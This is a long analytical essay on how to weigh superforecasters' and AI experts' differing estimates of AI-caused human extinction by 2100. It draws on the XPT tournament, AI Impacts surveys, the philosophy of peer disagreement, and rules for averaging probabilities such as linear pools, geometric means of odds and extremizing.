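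One forecaster wrote in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but powerful forces deterred them, that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. North Korea held its first test nine years later. Judging by the pattern of forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues think that proliferation specialists generally knew these things and outsiders did not.

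In a follow-up article, *Exploring the Limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock called the proliferation experts' performance the surprise finding, because earlier work had suggested that specialists struggle to beat well-informed generalists. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), a commentary, suggests that proliferation is so technical that a well-informed "civilian" is almost bound to miss something important. Tetlock and colleagues point out that bomb-making follows well-defined engineering principles, while political science offers much less guidance on when borders will move. If this explanation is right, AI experts should have an advantage to the extent that extinction from AI is a technical question, but AI's novelty makes that extent harder to judge.

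Experts' accuracy probably depends on feedback too. Tetlock and colleagues expected experts to do well only where they could learn how accurate their judgments were. Proliferation specialists in 1997 could study countries that had built a bomb, and others, such as Sweden and Brazil, that had started a weapons programme and given it up. People who study extinction from AI have no such past cases.

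The proliferation result is also weaker than it looks in the table. The same three countries account for every case of proliferation, and forecasts about one country over different periods tend to be right or wrong together. Participants spent only about a minute on each country. The generalists were also not superforecasters. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that selecting superforecasters improves accuracy by 25% to 40% on short-range questions, so superforecasters might have come close to the proliferation experts.

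The probability scale is an even bigger obstacle to applying the result to AI. Participants had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and Tetlock told them to write zero for anything closer to zero than to 10%. An expert who put the risk at 3% and a superforecaster who put it at 0.38% would both have answered zero.

The exercise also tested how people handle longer periods. If the chance of an event in one period is $f$ and stays the same, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in $T$ periods is

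$$1-(1-f)^T$$

A 10% risk every five years compounds to about 41% over 25 years. Most participants who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too slowly as the period grew. Superforecasters, who are used to three-month questions, might make the same mistake about 2100, which would make their estimate of extinction risk too low. The proliferation experts came closest to compounding the risk correctly, but a statistical test found no clear effect of expertise, so this is only a weak reason to prefer specialists.

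Of Tetlock's questions, the one that most resembles the question about AI extinction was about nuclear war. In 1997 he asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which nobody had done since 1945. The proliferation experts gave an average of 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, while the generalists gave 13% and 18%. The experts scored better because nobody used one, but they would have scored worse than the generalists if someone had done so in the first ten years. For the next 100 years, the horizon closest to the XPT's, the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%.

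The experts were also less worried about both proliferation and nuclear war. The study gives outsiders some reason to listen to specialists on a technical subject, whether the specialists are more or less worried than others, but no reason to assume that the more worried group is better informed.

### Which experts?

An "AI expert" may be someone who builds AI systems, studies their dangers, or works at a leading AI company. Some people do all three, but the arguments for trusting experts don't apply equally to everyone. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, though many have probably never thought hard about extinction. Risk researchers know the debate but may never have trained a large model. Employees of the leading companies see new systems before anyone else, but they also have salaries and often shares at stake. That could push their estimates down, because alarm may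 bring unwelcome regulation, or up, because it may make their products sound powerful.

In the XPT, FRI's analysts gave all these people the same label, based on their publications and work history. One reader who looked for more detail in FRI's report found only one paragraph describing the experts. The 3% median came from just 29 answers, so a few more machine-learning researchers or risk researchers could have moved it noticeably.

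FRI's later adversarial collaboration, a 2023 project on why people disagree about AI risk, shows how much estimates depend on who is asked. According to Karger, its 11 "concerned" participants put the risk by 2100 at about 25%. FRI chose them because they were worried, so their estimate doesn't represent experts in general, though a journalist who interviewed only these 11 might well have reported it that way.

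AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger and better-defined group. Katja Grace, who leads the work, ran surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The third, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes it less likely that one kind of researcher dominated the answers, though worried people may still have been keener to reply.

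AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Half the respondents answered 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The article reports that critics object to the question's framing because it encourages people to see AI as a threat to humanity.

The 5% is not directly comparable with the XPT experts' 3%, because disempowerment includes futures in which billions of people survive but have lost control over what happens to them, and because the question set no deadline. Someone who answered 5% might have put the probability of extinction alone by 2100 at 4% or at 0.4%.

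AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024, with 1,580 respondents, and published the results in September 2026. Even those answers are now nearly two years old, which is a drawback for anyone who asks experts because they notice changes early.

For an outsider, the surveys are probably the better guide to what people who know the technology think, while the XPT is better for learning what a small group of specialists think after months of argument. Anyone who appeals to "the experts" should say which group they mean.

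### Objections to trusting the experts

Knowing how AI systems work is different from knowing how societies will respond to them, and humanity's survival to 2100 may depend as much on governments, companies and voters as on what AI can do. The XPT groups' largest disagreements seem to have been on questions where technical knowledge is least useful. The experts expected advanced AI, which FRI defined by a long list of capabilities, by 2046, while the superforecasters expected it by 2060. The experts thought AI would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050.

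These gaps are small compared with the disagreement about what AI would do to the economy. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave a 2% to 3% chance. Karger also said that the less worried participants were more confident that regulation or collective action would keep people from using risky systems. Predicting such responses is closer to the work of Tetlock's border specialists, who did no better than generalists.

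The experts can reply that part of the disagreement is still technical. According to Karger, the less worried participants also expected progress to slow and were more hopeful that researchers would make AI systems follow human values. AI researchers should know more about both than someone skilled at forecasting elections. Some risk experts also study regulation, and predicting a government's decisions a year ahead is very different from predicting how governments will treat a new technology in 2070. This defence is reasonable, but it gives the experts an advantage on only part of the question.

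The history of predictions about AI is a more direct reason for doubt. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Breezy Scroll's news article *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* mentions a 2012 study that found experts' long-term predictions about AI no more accurate than those of non-experts. It adds that the 2023 survey team itself said AI researchers are not experts in forecasting where AI is heading.

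The 2012 finding deserves some caution, because many long-term predictions about AI could not yet be checked that year and others may have been impossible to score. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy warns in its review *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that nobody can reliably judge a forecast whose wording is too vague. The record before 2022 looks poor, but researchers have measured it badly.

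The 2023 survey raises another doubt, which can be checked now. As a group, the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better should also be able to do every job. The 69-year gap suggests that the respondents did not have a settled view of the future.

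The dates also changed quickly. In the 2022 survey, the date for outperforming humans at every task was 2060, and the date for automating all occupations was 2164. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, so the public could see the progress too. Some of the change may reflect different respondents, since AI Impacts expanded the survey from two publication venues to six. Still, a 13-year shift in the first date after ChatGPT's release doesn't look much like the early warning experts are supposed to provide.

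Defenders of the experts can reply that AI researchers have erred in both directions. Simon expected too much too soon, while recent researchers have had to bring their dates forward. The XPT's experts predicted that the largest AI training run by 2024 would cost about $65 million, and the superforecasters predicted about $35 million. Karger expected both figures to prove too low, especially the superforecasters', although the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate across all the questions it scored. Defenders can add that if nobody can predict AI well, nobody should be confident that the risk is as low as 0.38%. That is a good argument against dismissing the danger, but it doesn't particularly support an estimate of 3%.

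People who choose to study a danger tend to believe in it already, which makes their alarm weaker evidence. Tetlock and colleagues tested a related worry, that specialists exaggerate risks to make their work seem more important. They found the opposite for nuclear proliferation, where experts overestimated the risk less than generalists did. When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. But those experts could learn from past cases, which AI-risk experts lack. The survey of AI researchers is better evidence against the first objection. AI Impacts chose them because they had published in the field, whether or not they worried about AI's dangers, and half still gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment. An interest in those dangers can't easily explain that figure, although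 some respondents may have written 5% just to mean "unlikely".

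## The case for averaging the two estimates, and which average to use

If neither group clearly deserves more trust, an outsider can average their estimates. People make different mistakes, and mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. If the experts overrate the risk and the superforecasters underrate it, as one XPT participant suspected, the average should be closer to the truth than at least one group's median.

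Averaging has some value even when the errors don't cancel. Call the two estimates $a$ and $b$ and the true probability $t$. Then

$$\left(\frac{a+b}{2}-t\right)^2=\frac{(a-t)^2+(b-t)^2}{2}-\left(\frac{a-b}{2}\right)^2$$

The left side is the squared error of the average. The first term on the right is the expected squared error from choosing a group by coin toss, and the second term is positive whenever the groups disagree. So averaging has a lower expected squared error than the coin toss, whatever the true risk is. Suppose the true risk is 0.1%, below both medians. Working in percentage points, the coin toss has an expected squared error of about 4.2, and the average has a squared error of about 2.5. But an outsider who believed the superforecasters would have a squared error of about 0.08. Averaging reduces the expected error for people who can't tell which group is better, but it can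 increase the error for people who can.

Averaging also works best with many independent opinions, and here we have only two medians. Each group's median has already removed many individual quirks, and medians also did well on the XPT's short-run questions. Most of the remaining error is shared by members of a group, and averaging across groups removes it only if the groups err in opposite directions.

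### Peers who disagree

Philosophers have debated the related question of how much people should change their minds when someone equally capable disagrees with them. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends the "equal weight view", which says that you should give the conclusions of an epistemic peer, roughly someone you think is as likely as you to be right, the same weight as your own. If you favoured your own opinion whenever the two of you disagreed, you would eventually conclude that your peer had made most of the mistakes and that you were the better judge. Elga considers this absurd because nobody would have checked any of the answers.

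David Christensen, another philosopher sympathetic to splitting the difference, uses the example of two friends who work out an even share of a restaurant bill in their heads. They have equally good records, but one gets $43 and the other $45. Each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely. Neither should conclude that the share is $44, which is probably wrong whoever made the mistake. "Splitting the difference" here means dividing one's confidence between the two answers, not adopting the number halfway between them.

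In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), Thomas Kelly objects to equal weight and defends the Total Evidence View. On this view, what people should believe after a disagreement depends on all their evidence, including the evidence they were arguing about. A friend who added up the bill correctly still has the bill and her sound calculation as evidence, along with the news that her friend got a different answer. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* accepts something close to equal weight but describes Kelly's challenge as ingenious, because the original evidence can break the symmetry between two peers and entitle one to favour her own opinion.

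Kelly's objection matters less to an outsider who can't assess the arguments about AI. Such a person has little evidence beyond the two estimates and some facts about who made them, so the Total Evidence View gives no particular reason to move away from the middle. But if a reader who can follow part of the debate notices that one side's case depends on a plain mistake, she would be wrong to ignore it just because both sides have good credentials.

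The two XPT groups may not be peers. Kelly describes peers as people who share the same evidence and have no particular reason, such as a difference in track record, to think one of them more reliable. The groups come fairly close to this description, since they spent months exchanging arguments and were about equally accurate on the short-run questions. But many of the experts had done years of earlier reading, and the superforecasters had a longer record of accurate prediction. Elga argues that his view also covers advisers who are better or worse judges than oneself, so an outsider who sees a difference between the groups can weight their estimates unequally.

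Elga rejects the common worry that, because intelligent friends disagree about most interesting questions, equal weight would force people to suspend judgment on almost all of them. Large disputes usually involve many smaller ones, and if you think someone is wrong about most of the smaller ones, you have reason not to count her as a peer on the large one. An XPT superforecaster could discount experts who expected explosive economic growth and weak regulation for this reason, and the experts could discount her for the same reason. An outsider with no opinion on growth or regulation doesn't have this reason to discount either group.

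### What the common rules do to 0.38% and 3%

The philosophical argument doesn't settle how to combine two probabilities into one. In *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, Jehle and Fitelson tried to state the view as a precise rule for people who update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem, and found that the most obvious versions don't work. People who combine forecasts in practice mostly choose among a few rules.

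The simplest is the arithmetic mean, also called the linear pool. If $n$ forecasters give probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the pooled probability is

$$p=\frac{p_1+p_2+\dots+p_n}{n}$$

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, call the arithmetic mean the most popular way to combine experts' forecasts. The arithmetic mean of 0.38% and 3% is 1.69%.

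With only two estimates, the median is the same as the arithmetic mean. An outsider could instead take the median of every participant's answer, but 88 superforecasters and only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, so the result would depend heavily on how many people FRI had recruited from each group.

The geometric mean of odds multiplies the forecasters' odds together and takes the $n$-th root, which is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. The Good Judgment Project's rule does this and then raises the result to a power. The superforecasters' odds are about 0.0038 and the experts' about 0.0309. The square root of their product is about 0.0109, or a probability of 1.07%. That is about 2.8 times the superforecasters' probability, and the experts' probability is about 2.8 times this average.

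Extremizing means raising the pooled odds to a power $a$, as the project did. If $a$ is above 1, the forecast moves away from 50%, so 70% goes up and 30% goes down. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) applies the same adjustment to means and medians of probabilities. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) proposes a formula with one adjustable parameter that works like a geometric mean of odds raised to such a power. The formula did better than several widely used rules on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people.

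The unadjusted rules treat outliers differently. Suppose 28 of 29 experts say 1% and one says 50%. The median is 1%, the geometric mean of odds is about 1.2%, and the arithmetic mean is 2.7%. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero, however many experts give higher answers. Some XPT participants did answer zero, so anyone applying this rule to the individual answers would first have to decide how to handle those zeros.

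The choice of average matters more when the estimates are further apart. At the end of FRI's adversarial collaboration, the skeptics' median for the risk by 2100 was 0.12% and the concerned participants' was 20%. The table also includes results for an outsider who gives the more worried group only 10% of the weight. In that case, the geometric rule raises that group's odds to the power 0.1 and the other group's to the power 0.9, then multiplies them.

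| Rule | 0.38% and 3% (XPT) | 0.12% and 20% (adversarial collaboration) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.69% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.07% | 1.7% |
| Arithmetic mean, 10% weight on higher figure | 0.64% | 2.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds, 10% weight on higher figure | 0.47% | 0.20% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized with $a=2.5$ | 0.001% | 0.004% |

The two equal-weight averages are fairly close for the XPT medians, and few decisions would depend on the difference. For the adversarial collaboration they differ almost sixfold, a gap nearly as large as the original disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts.

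### Which rule fits which disagreement

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes when the arithmetic mean is right. Suppose, as in the restaurant bill example, that one expert has taken all the available information into account, the others add nothing, and you can't tell which expert this is, even after hearing their answers. Then the probability of the event is the average of the experts' estimates, weighted by how likely each is to be that expert. An outsider with equal confidence in the superforecasters and the experts gets 1.69%.

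The geometric mean of odds fits a different situation, in which both groups interpret the same evidence, each with some random error. If a group is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low, its errors are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so it makes sense to average on that scale. An arithmetic mean would lean towards the higher estimate, because being three times too high is a much bigger error in percentage points than being three times too low.

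This difference is large when the probabilities are small. In a linear pool, the result can't fall below the higher estimate multiplied by its weight. With 10% of the weight on the concerned participants' 20%, the result is at least 2%, and the skeptics' 0.12% adds only about 0.1 of a percentage point. If the skeptics had said one in a million, the result would still be 2%. So an outsider who is 90% sure the skeptics are right still ends up with an estimate about 18 times as high as theirs.

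People who dislike this result can point to a counterexample from the discussion under *Average probabilities, not log odds*. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a very good investment. The geometric mean of odds is about one in 20 million. Another participant replied with a case where the arithmetic mean does better. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and give tiny probabilities. The tenth is right, having looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The estimates have the same pattern in both cases, so nobody can choose the right rule without knowing how people arrived at them.

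Defenders of the geometric mean also have evidence from ordinary forecasting. Several people in the same discussion report that averaging log odds, or taking the median, beats the arithmetic mean on Metaculus questions. One of them ran a simulation in which experts check on a developing situation at random times. Those who check later know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts. Averaging log odds gives those forecasts more influence, and in the simulation it was more accurate than the arithmetic mean. In the XPT, though, the superforecasters gave the more extreme estimate, 0.38%, without having seen a later stage of AI development than the experts had, so it isn't clear that they were the better-informed group.

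For the XPT medians, the arithmetic mean seems the better choice. A median of 88 answers doesn't move much by chance, and the gap persisted through four months of argument. The two groups also differed by a similar ratio on nuclear war. These facts suggest that the gap comes more from lasting differences in assumptions than from random error in reading the same evidence. The arithmetic mean also suits people who weigh costs and benefits. If an outsider thinks each group is equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives the correct expected loss, which is the average of the losses each group would predict.

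But this only replaces the question of how to average with that of how much weight each group deserves. A linear pool is easy to push upwards, because a group that claims disaster is certain adds a percentage point to the estimate for every percentage point of weight it gets. An outsider therefore has to judge whether an alarming group has a 10% or a 1% chance of being right, and people are probably not much better at that than at judging the risk itself.

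Another objection to the arithmetic mean, which Wilson raises in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, is that averaging two estimates and then updating on new evidence can give a different answer from updating first. Suppose some warning sign is 20 times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it is not. Averaging the XPT medians and then updating on the sign gives about 25.6%. If each group updates first, the superforecasters reach about 7% and the experts about 38%, which average to 22.7%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 17.8% in either order.

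This is less of a problem for the arithmetic mean than it seems. Seeing the warning sign would also be evidence about which group is right, because the experts thought it more likely than the superforecasters did. By Bayes' rule, it should raise the weight on the experts from 50% to about 59%. With the new weights, averaging after the update also gives 25.6%. The inconsistency comes from keeping the weights equal after learning something that favours one of the groups.

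### Why extremizing is hard to defend here

With an exponent of 2.5, which Baron and colleagues use as an illustration, the geometric mean of 1.07% falls to about 0.001%, or roughly one in 80,000. An outsider who started by giving the experts half the weight would end up with an estimate about 300 times lower than the superforecasters' own.

Baron and colleagues give two reasons for extremizing. First, random errors near the ends of the scale pull an arithmetic mean towards the middle, because a forecast that should be 1% can err much further up than down. This doesn't affect medians, such as the XPT figures. Second, forecasters give less extreme answers when they know they lack information, although the group as a whole may have it.

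That second reason depends on people holding different information. XPT participants had months to share what they knew, so the two groups had many of the same facts by the end. Baron and colleagues say that when all forecasters know they have all the available information, the exponent should be 1, which leaves the forecast unchanged. They also found that people who rated themselves as more expert needed less adjustment. For medians, the best exponent was 1.78 for the self-rated experts and 2.34 for everyone else. Even an exponent of 1.78 would cut the pooled XPT estimate to about 0.03%, less than a tenth of the superforecasters' figure. These exponents come from questions about world events, mostly with answers far above 1%, so there is no reason to expect them to work in this range.

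It isn't even clear that the adjustment should go downwards. Lichtendahl and colleagues argue that how extreme a forecast is depends on its distance from the base rate rather than from 50%. In Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one, although 40% is closer to 50%. When experts have independent information, their combined forecast should be further from the base rate than their average is. When they share much of their information, the adjustment should be smaller, and sometimes the combined forecast should even be closer to the base rate than the average is. Lichtendahl and colleagues tested their method on loan defaults and faulty used cars, with forecasts from statistical models, so the tests provide little evidence about human judgment of extinction risk. But their argument about the base rate doesn't depend on the tests.

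The effect on AI risk could be enormous. Suppose two forecasters start from the same prior odds $o_0$, gather entirely separate evidence and reach odds $o_1$ and $o_2$. By Bayes' rule, the combined odds are

$$\frac{o_1\times o_2}{o_0}$$

The division is needed because both forecasts already include the prior, which should count only once. If the superforecasters and the experts had both started from a 10% risk, combining their separate evidence would give about 0.1%. Starting from 0.1% would give about 10.5%. The same two estimates can therefore support an answer well below or well above both. Since the groups share much of their evidence, neither result is a serious estimate of the risk. But anyone who wants to extremize has to state a base rate for AI extinction, and that is a large part of what the two groups disagree about.

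### Setting weights by test results

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to choose weights without relying on reputation. In his "classical model", experts answer the questions of interest along with test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each unknown quantity, an expert gives three numbers, which she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If she is well calibrated, then on 20 test questions about one true value should fall below her lowest number, nine between her lowest and middle numbers, nine between her middle and highest numbers, and one above her highest.

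The model then scores each expert in two ways. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. It falls sharply as more true values land outside the expert's ranges. An expert with three of the 20 true values below the range, three above and the rest split evenly scores about 0.10, while one with five below and five above scores about 0.0001. The information score rewards narrow ranges, so nobody can do well just by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The analyst multiplies the two scores and uses the products as weights in a linear pool, giving no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff. The cutoff is usually the value that makes the combined forecast score best on the test questions.

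Analysts have used the model on subjects such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear safety. Critics long complained that its apparent success came from testing the weights on the same questions used to set them. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke answered this by setting the weights on some questions and testing them on others. In these tests, Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies on a measure that combined calibration and information. Most of the gain came from narrower ranges, and equal weights were somewhat better calibrated.

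To use the model for AI extinction, an analyst would need test questions that call for the same skill. The XPT's short-run questions are the obvious candidates, though most were about ordinary developments over a few years. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because questions that resolve quickly are of debatable relevance to existential risk, and the most relevant ones may take decades to resolve. Cooke's test also measures how well people judge ranges for quantities, which is little help in determining whether someone who puts a rare event at 0.38% should have said 3%. There is no large set of comparable events to check that directly.

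Weighting the two groups by their accuracy on the short-run questions would probably give them close to equal weight, since both were about equally accurate. But the model scores individuals, and its calibration score is so steep that a few people could get most of the weight. FRI found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so whether those few were alarmed or calm would be largely luck. The resulting figure might look precise but depend on which three or four participants had done best on questions about other topics.

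### When the truth lies outside both estimates

Karger raised a more basic objection to averaging in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. He said that asking two groups for forecasts seems to imply that the true answer lies somewhere between their estimates, but nobody knows whether it does. Both estimates could be too high if people generally exaggerate very small probabilities, or too low if the most worried experts were too busy to take part. Averaging doesn't remove an error that both groups share, and the result can look more balanced than it is because it falls between two opposing sides.

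He suggests testing a decision with each figure. If the decision is the same at 0.3% and 3%, it doesn't depend on which group is right. If it changes, he thinks people should be less confident in their conclusion and ask how much uncertainty they can accept.

Matt Clancy's analysis of the returns to science shows why this is useful. Clancy compared the benefits of scientific progress, such as higher incomes and better health, with the danger that new knowledge, especially in biology, could help someone cause a catastrophe. Rodriguez and Harris quote Karger as saying that the most exciting use of the forecasts was to show how much the results depend on which forecasts are chosen. If Clancy had put a single average into his model, readers would have seen one answer about whether faster science is worth the risk, without knowing that superforecasters and experts might lead them to opposite conclusions.

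The same test works for AI policy. Suppose a safety rule is worth its cost only if the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 is above 0.2%. Both XPT medians exceed that threshold, so there is no need to average them. If the threshold is 1.5%, the experts' median exceeds it and the superforecasters' does not. The arithmetic mean of the two (1.69%) is also above 1.5%, but the geometric mean (1.07%) is below it, so a government that relied on an average would have its policy decided by the choice of formula.

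Agreement between the two medians under Karger's test can't guarantee that a decision is sound, because the truth may lie outside their range. A rule worth adopting only if the risk exceeds 5% would be rejected at both medians but accepted at the concerned participants' 20%, so it makes sense to try some figures outside the range as well. The test also can't settle a decision when the two medians support opposite choices. Rodriguez raised this problem in the interview, saying that people who need a number for a calculation will have to defer somehow. For them, a linear pool with openly stated weights is probably the least bad choice, because others can see how much each group contributes to the result and change the weights if they disagree.

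## How the organisers, the press and commentators read the 2022 result

The Forecasting Research Institute published the XPT results in July 2023 and left readers to decide which group to believe. In its announcement, it described experts and superforecasters as two groups with different claims to knowledge about humanity's future, and noted that their forecasts differed most, in percentage points, on AI and least on nuclear war. Its stated aims were mostly about method. It wanted a large set of forecasts that researchers could check in 2024, 2030 and 2050 to learn whether people who are accurate early on are also accurate later.

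Karger also had a more practical use in mind. He told Rodriguez and Harris that economists have regularly asked forecasters about inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s, and that he wanted something similar for extinction risk. People in policy debates often assume that the risk is large enough to matter without saying how large. With published figures, they can at least say whether they are more or less worried than the XPT participants, and why. Figures can serve this purpose even if they are wrong, so FRI could defend publishing them without claiming that anyone should adopt them.

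Hadshar, writing with FRI, says it is "unclear" what the forecasts tell us about AI risk. The answer depends partly on which group the reader already expects to be more accurate, and Hadshar finds little evidence on that. The same forecasts can also be reported in opposite ways. Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI. Hadshar notes that they therefore don't consider AI the main catastrophic danger, but do consider it about half as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

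FRI came closest to taking a side when it discussed reciprocal scoring, the method that paid people for predicting other participants' answers. The median estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the fifth of superforecasters who did this best, and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts. Both are below the median of 0.38% for all superforecasters. Hadshar thinks it plausible that people who are good at this task are also more accurate in general, which she says would justify giving their low estimates more weight. But the top fifth of experts was only five people, and the superforecasters scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Both groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well.

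In an appendix to the full report, FRI warned that nobody could claim the experts who signed up were representative of their fields. A reader who quoted this warning under the announcement expected most people to forget it. FRI had recruited partly through *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, an open call on a forum for effective altruists, which invited people to fill in a form about their views on existential risk. One participant later wrote in a comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten that FRI had selected him although he was neither an academic nor a superforecaster. He said he lost interest in the second stage and didn't know whether FRI had used any of his answers.

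### Karger's answer on whom to trust

Rodriguez asked Karger whether people should trust the experts or the superforecasters more. Karger gave the usual reason for trusting each group, the superforecasters' track record and the experts' closeness to a fast-changing technology, but would not choose between them. He thought both groups might be wrong, for the same reasons that made him wary of averaging.

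Rodriguez tried again, asking which group he would bet on to look more accurate once the shorter-run questions were resolved. Karger expected a mixed result, with each group more accurate on some questions and the experts perhaps more accurate on AI. He also said that he had strong beliefs about these risks and that the report had not affected them much. He had followed the debates as they happened, so this may suggest that they contained little to change a well-informed person's mind. But people with firm views usually learn less from others' forecasts than people with none, so an outsider could still reasonably change their views more than he did.

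Rodriguez's reaction shows how easily people can choose an authority to suit their opinion. Before seeing any numbers, she would have been excited to hear from the superforecasters, because she knew how well they handle probabilities. When she saw that their estimates were lower than some of her own, she wanted to give the experts more weight. She told Karger that this made her suspicious of herself. The best protection would be to decide each group's weight before looking at the results, but most people interested in the question have already seen them.

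### The journal version and the outside reviews

Karger and colleagues published the results in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025 and offered an explanation for the lack of agreement. They think that the participants behaved more like people looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed than like people carefully weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. Four months of discussion should have changed the views of people using Bayes' rule, but not necessarily those of people seeking confirmation, especially about dates so distant that nobody would ever show them to be wrong. Karger and colleagues point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run and overestimated how much long-run risk others saw.

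This fits their explanation, but also a less critical one that Karger had mentioned to Rodriguez and Harris. The beginning of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line, so someone who expects slow progress followed by explosive progress would make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100 without being biased. The search for confirming evidence could also affect both sides. A superforecaster who said 0.38% was just as safe from embarrassment as an expert who said 3%, but Karger and colleagues emphasise evidence that concerns only the worried participants.

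The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, had reviewed the earlier working paper. Its *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) came out on 29 July and its *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) on 1 August. According to *Deep Analysis*, an unverified, AI-written comparison of the working paper and the journal article, the evaluators suggested sharing the data and queried how FRI had framed its questions and defined expertise.

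In a comment on FRI's announcement, The Unjournal said it had asked the AI model Claude to compare the two versions. Claude concluded that the journal article left out several major suggestions, including a request for further statistical measures and inference. The Unjournal added that Claude or the evaluators might be mistaken, and that Karger and colleagues might have had good reasons for leaving the suggestions out. If Claude was right, the missing statistics matter particularly for the AI experts' median, because readers need to know how much a different group of 29 people could have changed it.

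### Scott Alexander's partial concession

The most detailed public response was Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*, published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in July 2023. Alexander had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, far above both groups' medians, and he asked whether he could honestly keep that estimate. He first considered the excuses he could make for keeping it.

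Some of Alexander's readers distrusted the incentives, because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction. Alexander replied that most of the prize money was for other things, such as persuading teammates, and that people had little to gain by misstating such low probabilities, since if humanity survived to 2100, a forecast of 3% would score almost as well as one of 0.4%. He was right that the payments gave people no obvious reason to lower their estimates, but they also gave people no direct reason to be accurate, because FRI didn't pay anyone for the beliefs behind the published medians. Alexander seems to forget this later in the essay, where he describes the participants as correctly incentivised and counts that as a reason to defer to them.

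He also rejected the idea that the forecasters were stupid. Both groups made sensible use of past data where it existed, for example on global warming and on how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency. For a major natural epidemic by 2100, he calculated a chance of about 20% from history alone. Experts said 8% and superforecasters 4%, and he thought modern medicine could justify either figure. He thought the two groups disagreed only about things that had never happened. But the experts' figure for epidemics was twice the superforecasters', so they also disagreed somewhat where both had centuries of records.

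Alexander had more sympathy for the excuse that the participants knew too little about the subject. He relied on an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster worried about AI, who found many of his colleagues inclined to dismiss recent progress as hype. Alexander thought that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and could not absorb them in a few months while also discussing dozens of other questions. A participant who replied to him in Astral Codex Ten complained instead that most of the worried participants understood machine learning only superficially and had not dealt with the best criticisms of their view.

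Alexander also partly accepted the excuse that events had overtaken the forecasts. The tournament took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. By the time he wrote, a leak had put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million, well above the $35 million that superforecasters expected for the largest training run by 2024. Superforecasters had also not expected an AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, until 2060. Experts had expected this in 2045. Alexander thought the 2030s now looked more likely. He guessed that the superforecasters might raise their estimate of an AI catastrophe from about 2% to 5%, based on how much forecasts had risen on the prediction website Metaculus.

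He doubted that they would go much further, because most of them already expected human-level AI by 2100 and disagreed with him about what would happen next. FRI had gone back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, and they mostly kept their answers. FRI's survey after the tournament also gives him some support. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. Hadshar reports the medians. The first row shows the survey participants' XPT answers.

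| Probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, assuming nothing about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

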